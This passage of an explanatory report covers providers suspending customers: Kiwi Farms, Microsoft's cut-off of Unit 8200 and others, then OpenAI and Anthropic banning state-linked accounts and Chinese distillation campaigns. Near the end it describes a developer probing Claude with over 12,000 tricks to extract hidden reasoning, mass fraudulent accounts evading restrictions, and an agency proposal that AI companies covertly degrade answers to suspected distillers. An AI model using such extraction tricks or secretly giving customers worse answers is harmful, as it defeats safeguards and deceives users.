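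The best measurements are of Kiwi Farms. Vu and colleagues collected all its public posts, about 10.1 million by 59,000 users since 2013, along with messages from its Telegram channels and estimates of web traffic. Using data from July to December 2022, they compared activity before and after Cloudflare blocked the forum on 3 September. The block reduced posting by only about 20% at first, and searches for the forum rose sevenfold. Posting stopped only when the other suppliers had also stopped serving the forum. After the forum returned for the second time, its posts, active users and traffic settled at about half their earlier levels.

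This was a comparison over time, without a matched group of forums that stayed online. But activity on the main rival forum did not change significantly, which makes a general decline an unlikely explanation and suggests that few members moved there. Members went to Telegram while their own forum was down and left Telegram when it returned.

Vu and colleagues also report that 87% of casual users left, while about half of the core members, the 9% who had written most of the posts, stayed. Both figures exaggerate the departures because they include everyone who had posted since 2013, so a person who lost interest in 2015 is counted as leaving in 2022. The fall in activity by half is more reliable, but the forum regained its old level at some point, despite further attacks and outages in 2023. The campaign was meant to reduce offline harassment, but nobody measured whether the forum's members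 harassed fewer people offline.

When a site loses users, they may go elsewhere. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels of Americans who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company track their browsing. It compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe networks. While Parler was offline, its users' chance of visiting another fringe network on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones, relative to the comparison group. Their total use of fringe networks, including Parler, did not fall significantly.

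### Why a training run is harder to move

Kiwi Farms survived because a forum needs little computing power. The text of ten million posts fits on a laptop, so the forum's owner could keep a full copy, and almost any small host could run the site. When companies that protect sites from junk traffic refused him, he built his own defence from free software.

An AI developer could not continue a large training run on a small host like Vanwatech, even if it had kept a copy of the half-trained model. It would need a large provider with enough free chips, or its own data centre, which would take far longer to build than a hosting company takes to found. A cut-off that interrupts a website for days or weeks could therefore stop a training run for much longer. A single provider might also be able to do this alone, whereas it took half a dozen companies to interrupt Kiwi Farms.

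The difference is smaller once training is over. Running a finished model for a modest number of users takes far fewer chips than training it, so a developer with its own copy of the weights could move the model to another supplier more easily.

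## Microsoft and three state-linked customers, 2025

In 2025 three customers lost Microsoft services: an Israeli military intelligence unit, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and an Indian oil refiner partly owned by a Russian state company. Their use of the cloud was hidden from the public, unlike the posts that led to the removal of Parler and Kiwi Farms, which anyone could read. Microsoft acted against the intelligence unit under its own terms of service. The other two lost services after governments imposed sanctions on them, which are legal bans on dealing with named people or companies.

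### Unit 8200's phone calls

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents.

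According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a customised area of Azure, kept separate from other customers. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit began building it together in early 2022, and sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

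By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Dozens of Israeli army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, so this total doesn't show how much belonged to Unit 8200. Sources later told the Guardian that the recorded calls took up to 8,000 terabytes.

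Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the recordings often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank and that the unit had used them to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

How much Microsoft knew is disputed. The company told the reporters that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting, and that it had never known of the surveillance of civilians. But an intelligence source said the unit had told executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that it was out of server space and that the files were audio, so they could easily have guessed the rest. After publication, the Israeli military said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, a claim that Microsoft's own findings soon made hard to believe.

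### Two reviews of the same customer

Microsoft had already investigated the Israeli military's use of its products that spring, after earlier press reports and staff protests. It interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. In a statement first issued in May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

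On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the new allegations, with help from a technical consulting firm. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, announced the first results to staff on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He said two principles had guided the work: Microsoft does not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not read a customer's content in this kind of investigation.

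The investigators therefore worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. The records contained "evidence that supports elements of The Guardian's reporting", such as the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

Billing records alone can't show that the stored data consisted of phone calls, though internal emails might if someone at Microsoft had written about the calls. Microsoft has not published the records, so outsiders cannot tell how far it confirmed the allegation itself and how far it relied on the journalists' sources. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not look up without breaking its privacy promises.

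The earlier reviewers also had access to business records but missed the problem, probably in part because their question was broader. Finding out whether an army has used Azure to harm anyone means searching a great many records, whereas the August article narrowed the search by naming a unit, a type of file and a data centre.

Microsoft also depended on what its employees in Israel told it. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that senior figures at headquarters feared some of those employees had not been fully open about what they knew. People familiar with the inquiry said it examined whether staff had felt torn between the company and the military after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were its reservists. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head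 of its Israeli business would leave.

Microsoft knew what to investigate only because intelligence officers talked to reporters and someone leaked Microsoft's internal documents. Few customers attract that much attention, and an AI developer with a small, loyal staff might never attract it.

### What Microsoft disabled

Microsoft turned off some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, described the decision as the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

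Smith told staff that the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* said that the company still supplied the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group led by Microsoft workers, complained that the company had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

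Microsoft could cut off one unit while continuing to serve the ministry because large customers divide their work among many subscriptions, which the provider can disable separately. This is much more precise than anything Cloudflare could do to Kiwi Farms, but less precise than removing only the recordings. The military might still be able to do the same work under a subscription that Microsoft had not identified.

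The ministry had far more time to prepare than Parler. Fifty days passed between the Guardian's article and Smith's announcement, whereas AWS gave Parler about 31 hours. Microsoft told Israeli officials of its decision late in the week before the announcement. It discussed the decision with the ministry and gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use complied with the terms. Microsoft did not specify in its summary whether it gave them this chance before or after it turned off the services.

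Newspapers called the measure a termination, but Microsoft later called it a "suspension decision". Sources told the Guardian that Microsoft had informed Israel of a violation of its terms, but neither Smith's message nor the summary states outright that the unit broke them.

The rule against mass surveillance was also less prominent beforehand than Microsoft's later statements imply. When Microsoft summarised its terms in May 2025, it mentioned bans on harming people and on affecting them in ways the law prohibits, but not mass surveillance. From August onwards, it said its standard terms forbid mass surveillance. A broad ban on harm may well cover recording a whole population's calls, but a customer reading the May summary would have had to infer that.

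Covington's report remains unpublished. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says it joined Amnesty International, Access Now and two other groups in a letter on 7 May 2026 asking Microsoft to release the report's findings. Microsoft answered the wider criticism four weeks later with its five-page summary, which does not mention the departures from its Israeli subsidiary. In the summary, Microsoft promises to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, periodically check how its policies apply as circumstances change, and give employees a channel for reporting concerns anonymously.

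Microsoft also promises to review how it handles security clearances issued by foreign governments. This may matter more than the other measures, because an employee with a clearance may know exactly what a military customer is doing but be legally forbidden to tell headquarters. Neither training nor an anonymous channel would help much in that case.

Microsoft dropped work for Unit 8200 even though it had estimated in 2023 that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. By the summer of 2025 the company was under pressure over the relationship. An engineer had interrupted Nadella's speech at its annual conference, 60 investors had demanded a review of how it monitored customers, and in late August protesters occupied Smith's office. But in December shareholders voted down a proposal to assess the company's human rights checks, as The National reported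 in *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

### Where the recordings went

The recordings had apparently left the Netherlands by the time Microsoft acted. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's report, cites people familiar with the transfer who said it took place in early August, within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions about this.

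Copying 8,000 terabytes in a week takes a steady connection of a little over 100 gigabits per second. An ordinary business couldn't manage that, but a military that rents from several of the largest cloud companies could. Microsoft could have frozen the account when it opened the review on 15 August, but the data had reportedly gone by then. To stop the recordings from being moved, it would have had to act on a newspaper's allegations within a few days, before checking them.

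It is still unconfirmed whether Amazon received the recordings, but more recent documents show that the Israeli military did use Amazon for similar surveillance. Perspektif's *İsrail'in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon'un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) reported in November 2026 that, according to documents obtained by the Guardian, the military had moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians by facial recognition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had also written to Amazon about the company's work for Israel, and complained that Amazon had not even acknowledged the request.

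In The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*, Israeli military officials said that Unit 8200 had backed up its data before the cut-off and lost nothing. A US criminal case has since cast doubt on this. Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the 7 October attacks, is contesting six recordings of phone calls that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, gave to the FBI. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, a Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israel had been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the services that held them.

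If that filing is accurate, the backup was incomplete and the cut-off affected work beyond one unit's surveillance project. The filing does not show that Microsoft deleted anything, and the court had not ruled on the recordings when the article appeared in October 2026. Even so, a suspension meant to protect Palestinians from surveillance may have made it harder to prosecute a suspected attacker, and perhaps harder for the suspect to test the evidence. Microsoft and the ministry probably did not anticipate this in September 2025.

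The cut-off ended Microsoft's part in the project but probably not the project itself, since storage is easy to buy elsewhere and the customer was a state with money and several suppliers. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, still saw it as an important change, because a private company had used a "kill switch" against a state's surveillance programme. He doubted that courts or other officials would restrain an intelligence agency in wartime, so he thought a supplier's refusal could be a useful check.

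Berger was uneasy about the same power because a company might use it to drop a programme that is lawful and justified. He also could not see an obvious place to draw the line. If storing the calls in Azure is unacceptable, an agency's use of Excel or Windows for the same purpose might be too. He expected security agencies that feared a cut-off to avoid private suppliers, particularly foreign ones. An agency can instead have the supplier give up the power in advance.

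### A contract that rules out suspension

Under Project Nimbus, a contract signed in 2021, Amazon and Google supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its security services and military units. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents that included a finalised version of the contract. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republished their investigation, reports that the contract prohibits the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaks their terms of service. The extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* add that the companies may not suspend or withdraw Israel's access on those grounds.

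Israeli officials had foreseen lawsuits and pressure of the kind Microsoft later faced. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations could lead to court orders restricting cloud services to Israel. It also warned that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Unit 8200 still went ahead with storing data there. The Nimbus contract also requires its cloud providers to secretly tell Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over Israeli data, an arrangement the reporters called the "winking mechanism".

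Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligation. Google had earlier told the Intercept that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the contract was not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services* quotes the statement. Amazon declined to comment for that article.

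Google's statement is consistent with the leaked contract, because a ministry can agree to follow the rules while the company agrees not to cut it off for breaking them. Depending on clauses that are not public, Google might still complain, ask the ministry to stop, or sue for damages, but it would have given up the remedy that makes an acceptable use policy effective.

The Guardian also reported that Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and lost, and sources said that refusing some of Israel's demands had hurt its bid. If so, Microsoft was able to suspend Unit 8200 in 2025 partly because it had lost the larger contract in 2021, and the unit's reported next supplier had accepted those demands. Customers as large as a government can bargain over the suspension clause, and the biggest AI developers are large customers too. To win such a customer, a cloud company could give up its power to enforce any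 rule that exists only in its own terms of service.

### The prosecutor's email

A company's promise never to suspend a customer is less reliable when the law forbids serving that customer. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Under his order, anyone who gave Khan financial, material or technological support risked fines and prison.

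In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many European politicians and commentators took this as proof that the US government could disable a court in the Netherlands through an American supplier.

Microsoft disputed that reading, saying that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. In both versions, Khan lost his account and the court's other staff kept theirs. Microsoft's wording does not make clear whether its own engineers or the court's administrators disconnected him, or what would have happened to the court's contract if nobody had. If the court's administrators removed his account to protect hundreds of others, they were hardly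 acting freely.

In June the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges under the same order. Microsoft told the New York Times that it had not suspended their email, and that it had changed its policies since Khan's disconnection in the spring to protect customers in a similar position. The company did not explain in detail why the law required his disconnection but allowed the judges to keep their email. It may now treat the court, rather than the individual official, as its customer. The contrast suggests that a supplier has some room to interpret sanctions, and that one afraid of violating them may do more than they require.

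In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest refineries, at Vadinar in Gujarat. Rosneft, the Russian state-controlled oil company, owns 49% of it. On 18 July 2025 the European Union added Nayara to its sanctions list over the war in Ukraine, and four days later the company's staff lost access to their Outlook email and to Teams, Microsoft's messaging and meeting service.

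Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an order restoring the services. It argued that it had paid for its licences in full, that Microsoft was withholding Nayara's data, and that Microsoft had given no notice. It also pointed out that the sanctions were European, while Microsoft was American and Nayara Indian, and that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, when the case was due before the court, and the dispute ended without a ruling.

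Nayara's point about jurisdiction is weaker than it sounds, because EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and cover any business done wholly or partly there. Microsoft has European subsidiaries and data centres, so it had reason to worry about liability even for a customer in India. But it restored the services within about a week, while the sanctions were still in force, and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. Either it had found a lawful way to serve Nayara or it had decided that its first reading was too cautious. In both cases, it could have asked the EU before cutting off Nayara's email.

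| Customer | Trigger | Who made the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 | Microsoft's own terms of service | Microsoft | Some storage and AI services disabled; the military's other services continued |
| The court's prosecutor | Sanctions by Microsoft's home government | The United States | The prosecutor lost his email; the court kept its services, according to Microsoft |
| Nayara Energy | Sanctions by another jurisdiction where Microsoft does business | The European Union | Email and Teams restored after about eight days |

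Microsoft had the most freedom with Unit 8200. It had written the rule, it judged the evidence, and it could have issued a warning or done nothing. It took seven weeks to act, and the action it took was narrow.

When a government imposes sanctions, it has already chosen the target, so the provider has little to investigate beyond the customer's identity, which it usually knows from billing records. Sanctions are therefore much easier to enforce than a ban on mass surveillance or a rule about how customers train AI models. They also push the provider to act hastily, because it faces penalties for serving the customer too long and usually much smaller ones for cutting it off too soon. Nayara, for example, got less warning than an intelligence unit accused of mass surveillance.

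The US government has more power over Microsoft than European governments do. A company could, at great expense, move a customer's service out of Europe and away from its European subsidiaries, but Microsoft can't easily leave the jurisdiction of the United States, where it has its headquarters and its executives could face prosecution.

### Microsoft's promise to Europe

European governments had begun to worry about this hold before the news of Khan's email broke. On 30 April 2025 Smith published commitments to European customers. Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe, it would promptly contest the order by every legal means, including in court. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, and make it binding on the parent company and all its subsidiaries.

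Smith also planned for losing such a case. Microsoft would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use it, so they could keep running the services. A partner with the code would still need trained engineers, access to the data centres and ongoing security updates, so the plan is more convincing as a way to get through the first months than as a permanent replacement.

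The promise is narrower than its wording suggests. It concerns an order to stop cloud operations in Europe, while Khan lost his account because of sanctions on one person. Sanctions apply to everyone at once, so the government does not have to send Microsoft an order that the company could contest. To keep serving the customer, Microsoft would have to bring its own case against the sanctions, ask for a licence or take the risk of continuing without one. The contractual version also applies to national governments and the Commission, not to the court. Nayara, in India, fell outside the promise, and the authority behind its suspension was the European Union itself.

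A promise to go to court does not guarantee that the service stays on during the case. Unless a judge quickly suspended the order, Microsoft would have to obey it, and the customer would be offline while the case continued.

In June 2025 Microsoft expanded its "sovereign cloud" products for Europe. These include European data centres where staff who live in Europe control remote access, and versions of Microsoft's software that customers can run on their own premises. The same month a French Senate committee asked Microsoft France's director of legal affairs whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened. Access to data is a separate risk from suspension, but both come from Microsoft's duty to obey American law.

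By the end of 2025, no American order to shut down a European government's cloud had become public, so no court had tested Microsoft's promise. A customer that runs the software on its own machines is better protected than one that relies on Microsoft to win a lawsuit, as long as the software keeps working without Microsoft's permission.

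## AI companies that close state-linked accounts

When Microsoft investigated Unit 8200, it refused to read the unit's files and relied on journalists and its own business records. A company that sells access to an AI model can see much more of how customers use it, because every request and answer passes through the company's systems. Since 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have used this information to close accounts that they attribute to governments. Both companies also turn customers away based on their location or ownership, and in 2026 they accused Chinese competitors of evading these restrictions to copy their models.

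### Five groups in February 2024

OpenAI first reported publicly on misuse on 14 February 2024, when it and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups. Two of the groups had ties to the Chinese state, and the others to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Microsoft's security staff, who were tracking more than 300 such groups, recognised internet infrastructure belonging to the five and passed the details to OpenAI.

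According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly looked up public information, translated texts and asked for help with simple programming. Some also drafted emails probably meant to deceive people. Microsoft, in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), reported no significant attack that relied on the models, and compared one Chinese group's questions to ordinary search engine use.

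The companies therefore seem to have closed these accounts more because of who held them than because of what the holders had done. Microsoft made that a policy the same day. If a malicious group it already tracks is found using its AI services, Microsoft can disable the group's accounts without waiting for an attack. It also promised to warn other AI companies when it saw such a group on their services.

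### How the companies work now

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about its investigators' methods, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

Anthropic's detection starts with automated tools, its enforcement staff, tips from partners or public information. OpenAI also uses its own models to pursue leads and analyse suspects' activity. But a company that can read every conversation may still not recognise what the conversations are for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group of fraudulent dating apps that ran about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it revealed that the app was deceiving paying users.

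Investigators then try to work out who is behind the accounts. The best clues connect an account to something outside the company. In one case described in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, and the activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already known to outside security firms.

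Other attributions depend on resemblance to known operations. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes people who used ChatGPT to support apparently fraudulent applications for remote jobs. OpenAI could not determine their location or nationality, but their behaviour matched public accounts of North Korean schemes. Anthropic warns that skill has become a poor clue to who is behind a campaign, because AI lets one person run a campaign that used to require a team of specialists. Sometimes Anthropic names no sponsor. It found that one person in Bangladesh had been producing fake news favouring a political party, but found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

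When Anthropic decides to act, it bans the accounts, and sometimes the organisation they belong to, and adjusts its detection tools to recognise the same behaviour. None of its six steps gives the user a chance to respond before the ban. Microsoft gave Israel's defence ministry that chance, but a hacker warned in the same way could destroy evidence or move elsewhere.

The companies share some of what they learn with governments and each other. Under Microsoft's 2024 principles, when it warns another company, it also provides data so that company can check the finding and then apply its own rules. If recipients skip the check, a user could lose access to several services because of one mistaken attribution.

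Only some cases become public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported by October 2025, including ordinary scams. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that Anthropic's report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. To estimate how often Anthropic wrongly bans accounts as state-linked, an outsider would need to know how many such bans it made and how many it later reversed.

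### A research centre run from Russia

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had closed two clusters of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. A cluster is a group of accounts, of any size, that OpenAI attributes to the same operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian operation "Dark Clark". Its operators apparently used an invented person named Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America.

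The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of it seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees had apparently done real research without knowing they worked for Russians. The operators made some fake leaked documents with ChatGPT. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mostly used it to write progress reports for an unidentified superior.

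These reports are unusually good evidence, because the operators were describing their own work to someone they had no reason to mislead about its purpose. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, pointed out that they provide information about campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. The reports are less reliable about results, because people tend to exaggerate their success when reporting to a boss. The operators claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories. OpenAI still rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it disrupted.

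Readers can look for the centre's publications and for news articles that repeated its stories, but the link to Russia is harder to check. The operators hid their location with VPNs, which route a user's traffic through another country, and only OpenAI holds the account records and full conversations. OpenAI told the relevant authorities about the case.

Journalists could check part of an earlier case. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company closed another cluster of Russian accounts in August that was promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. In *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that researchers had complained of being falsely presented as affiliates of the institute. Their complaints are a good reason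 to distrust the institute but don't show who held the ChatGPT accounts.

### Three Iranian accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case involving three accounts, each of which it attributed to a different Iranian propaganda institution. One belonged to the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of Iran's culture ministry. The user of the second worked for a regional propaganda office that ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Anthropic linked the third to a senior official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, which belongs to a national propaganda body.

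The three used Claude to plan campaigns, write manuals, invent personas and turn government bulletins into posts that seemed to come from independent writers. They worked in six languages and planned to expand to 20. Some material targeted Bahá'ís, a persecuted religious minority, and some attributed false claims to Western research institutes. Anthropic saw the content on several platforms, including channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and rated the operation Category 3.

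Claude is not available in Iran, so the users signed up with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what they did there. Their documents carried official branding, and Anthropic found public sources that confirmed the roles of some of the people involved. Anthropic also had technical records of the accounts. It is hard to see why three people would invent government jobs and keep up the pretence through months of internal planning documents.

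Anthropic published the institutions' names, the operations' project codes, the code names of their "content factory" and the channels that carried their posts. It did not publish the conversations or account records, or name the official. Other platforms can use the published details to look for the same operation, and a researcher can check that the posts exist. Neither can confirm that Claude wrote the posts or that the account holders had the jobs they described.

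The number of accounts is a poor measure of an operation's size. Three state institutions used only three accounts in total, while the person in Bangladesh rotated through 29.

### Why the companies hold evidence back

AI companies have a good reason to hide how they detect misuse, because a banned user who learned what gave an account away could avoid the same mistake. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese AI developer that methodically tested the company's defences by sending more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic blocked most of the requests, but the developer used the few successful tricks in a much larger operation.

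Publishing some evidence would also expose other people. Conversations may name victims, and the addresses an attacker used may be those of machines at a business the attacker had broken into. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published details only of the infrastructure it believed the operators controlled, and gave the rest to Apple and Google privately.

These are stronger reasons to keep evidence from the public, and from the suspects in particular, than from an independent reviewer who has agreed to confidentiality. Other AI companies and governments sometimes receive more evidence than the public does, but their role is not to represent the user. Martin credits Anthropic with publishing more technical indicators than OpenAI does. Security teams can use such indicators to find the same attacker on their own networks, so at least some outsiders can test the company's conclusions.

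### Conduct and ownership

So far, AI companies appear to have closed most of these accounts at least partly for what their holders did, but they also exclude customers who have done nothing wrong. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled by owners in countries where it does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The ban includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic argued that the law in such countries can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if its staff would rather not.

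Under this rule, a Chinese retailer's subsidiary in Singapore would lose access to Claude even if it used Claude only to translate product descriptions. The subsidiary could read the rule in advance, and Anthropic could apply it from ownership records without reading any conversations. But the subsidiary could not keep its account by following Anthropic's other rules. The rule resembles sanctions in this respect, though Anthropic adopted it voluntarily. The order on foreign users that Anthropic received in June 2026 came from the US government.

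Companies can hide their owners too. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a shell company that had no obvious link to its parent and resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

A company can often close an account both for what the user did and for where the user is. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and Anthropic does not allow it from Iran, so the propagandists broke a rule just by using the services. Even if either company had misjudged what they were doing, it could still have closed the accounts because of their location.

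The two grounds are harder to separate in another case from Anthropic's report, involving four accounts whose holders produced material for Russian state media. Some used deception, such as passing Russian claims through several outlets so that the claims seemed independently confirmed. But one, an employee of a state-owned outlet, used Claude for headlines, screen captions and voiceover scripts. This is ordinary newsroom work apart from the sources, which included Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic treated all four accounts as influence operations. If it would let a private broadcaster do the same editing, it banned this user largely because of the employer.

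### Copying a model through false accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not serve China. A Chinese developer that wants to distil Claude therefore has to hide who it is.

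In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, that is, training their own models on its outputs. Just Security reported that, according to Anthropic, the three had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Distillation does commercial damage, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* adds a safety concern that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons.

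The closures did not stop it. By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers, and gave figures for five of them:

| Developer | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 5,380 in one network | Over 23 million | May to July |
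| DeepSeek | No figure | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 273 in one operation | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ, so the table is not a reliable ranking of the developers. Still, the total of about 190 million exchanges is more than ten times the February figure, though some of the increase may come from better detection.

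The developers generally reached Claude through resellers, which opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards or used credentials stolen from legitimate customers. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, so it can remove them together.

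Anthropic also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Through these requests, Anthropic saw surveillance data from cameras in Chengdu, a Chinese technology company's internal plans, and working login details for a Russian government database, all sent by people who had never knowingly dealt with Anthropic.

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic's report, published two days later, named all of these except StepFun and added Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap supports the accusations, although the agencies may have relied partly on data from the AI companies. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely"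 aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them. Most of these accounts therefore belong to commercial rivals, and calling them state-linked would go beyond the evidence.

Chinese officials reject the accusations. When the White House made its claims in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes an embassy spokesman dismissing the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had also defended distillation as a standard technique during talks that July.

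Distillation is, as the US agencies themselves say, "legitimate and useful". But that does not answer the allegations about stolen cards and false identities. Anthropic is investigating its own competitors and has a commercial interest in presenting their progress as copying. It is also unclear how much these competitors gained from distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

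The agencies also advised AI companies to subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, without telling the customer. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out. That could be more harmful than a wrongful ban, since a banned customer knows to complain or look for another supplier.

### After the ban

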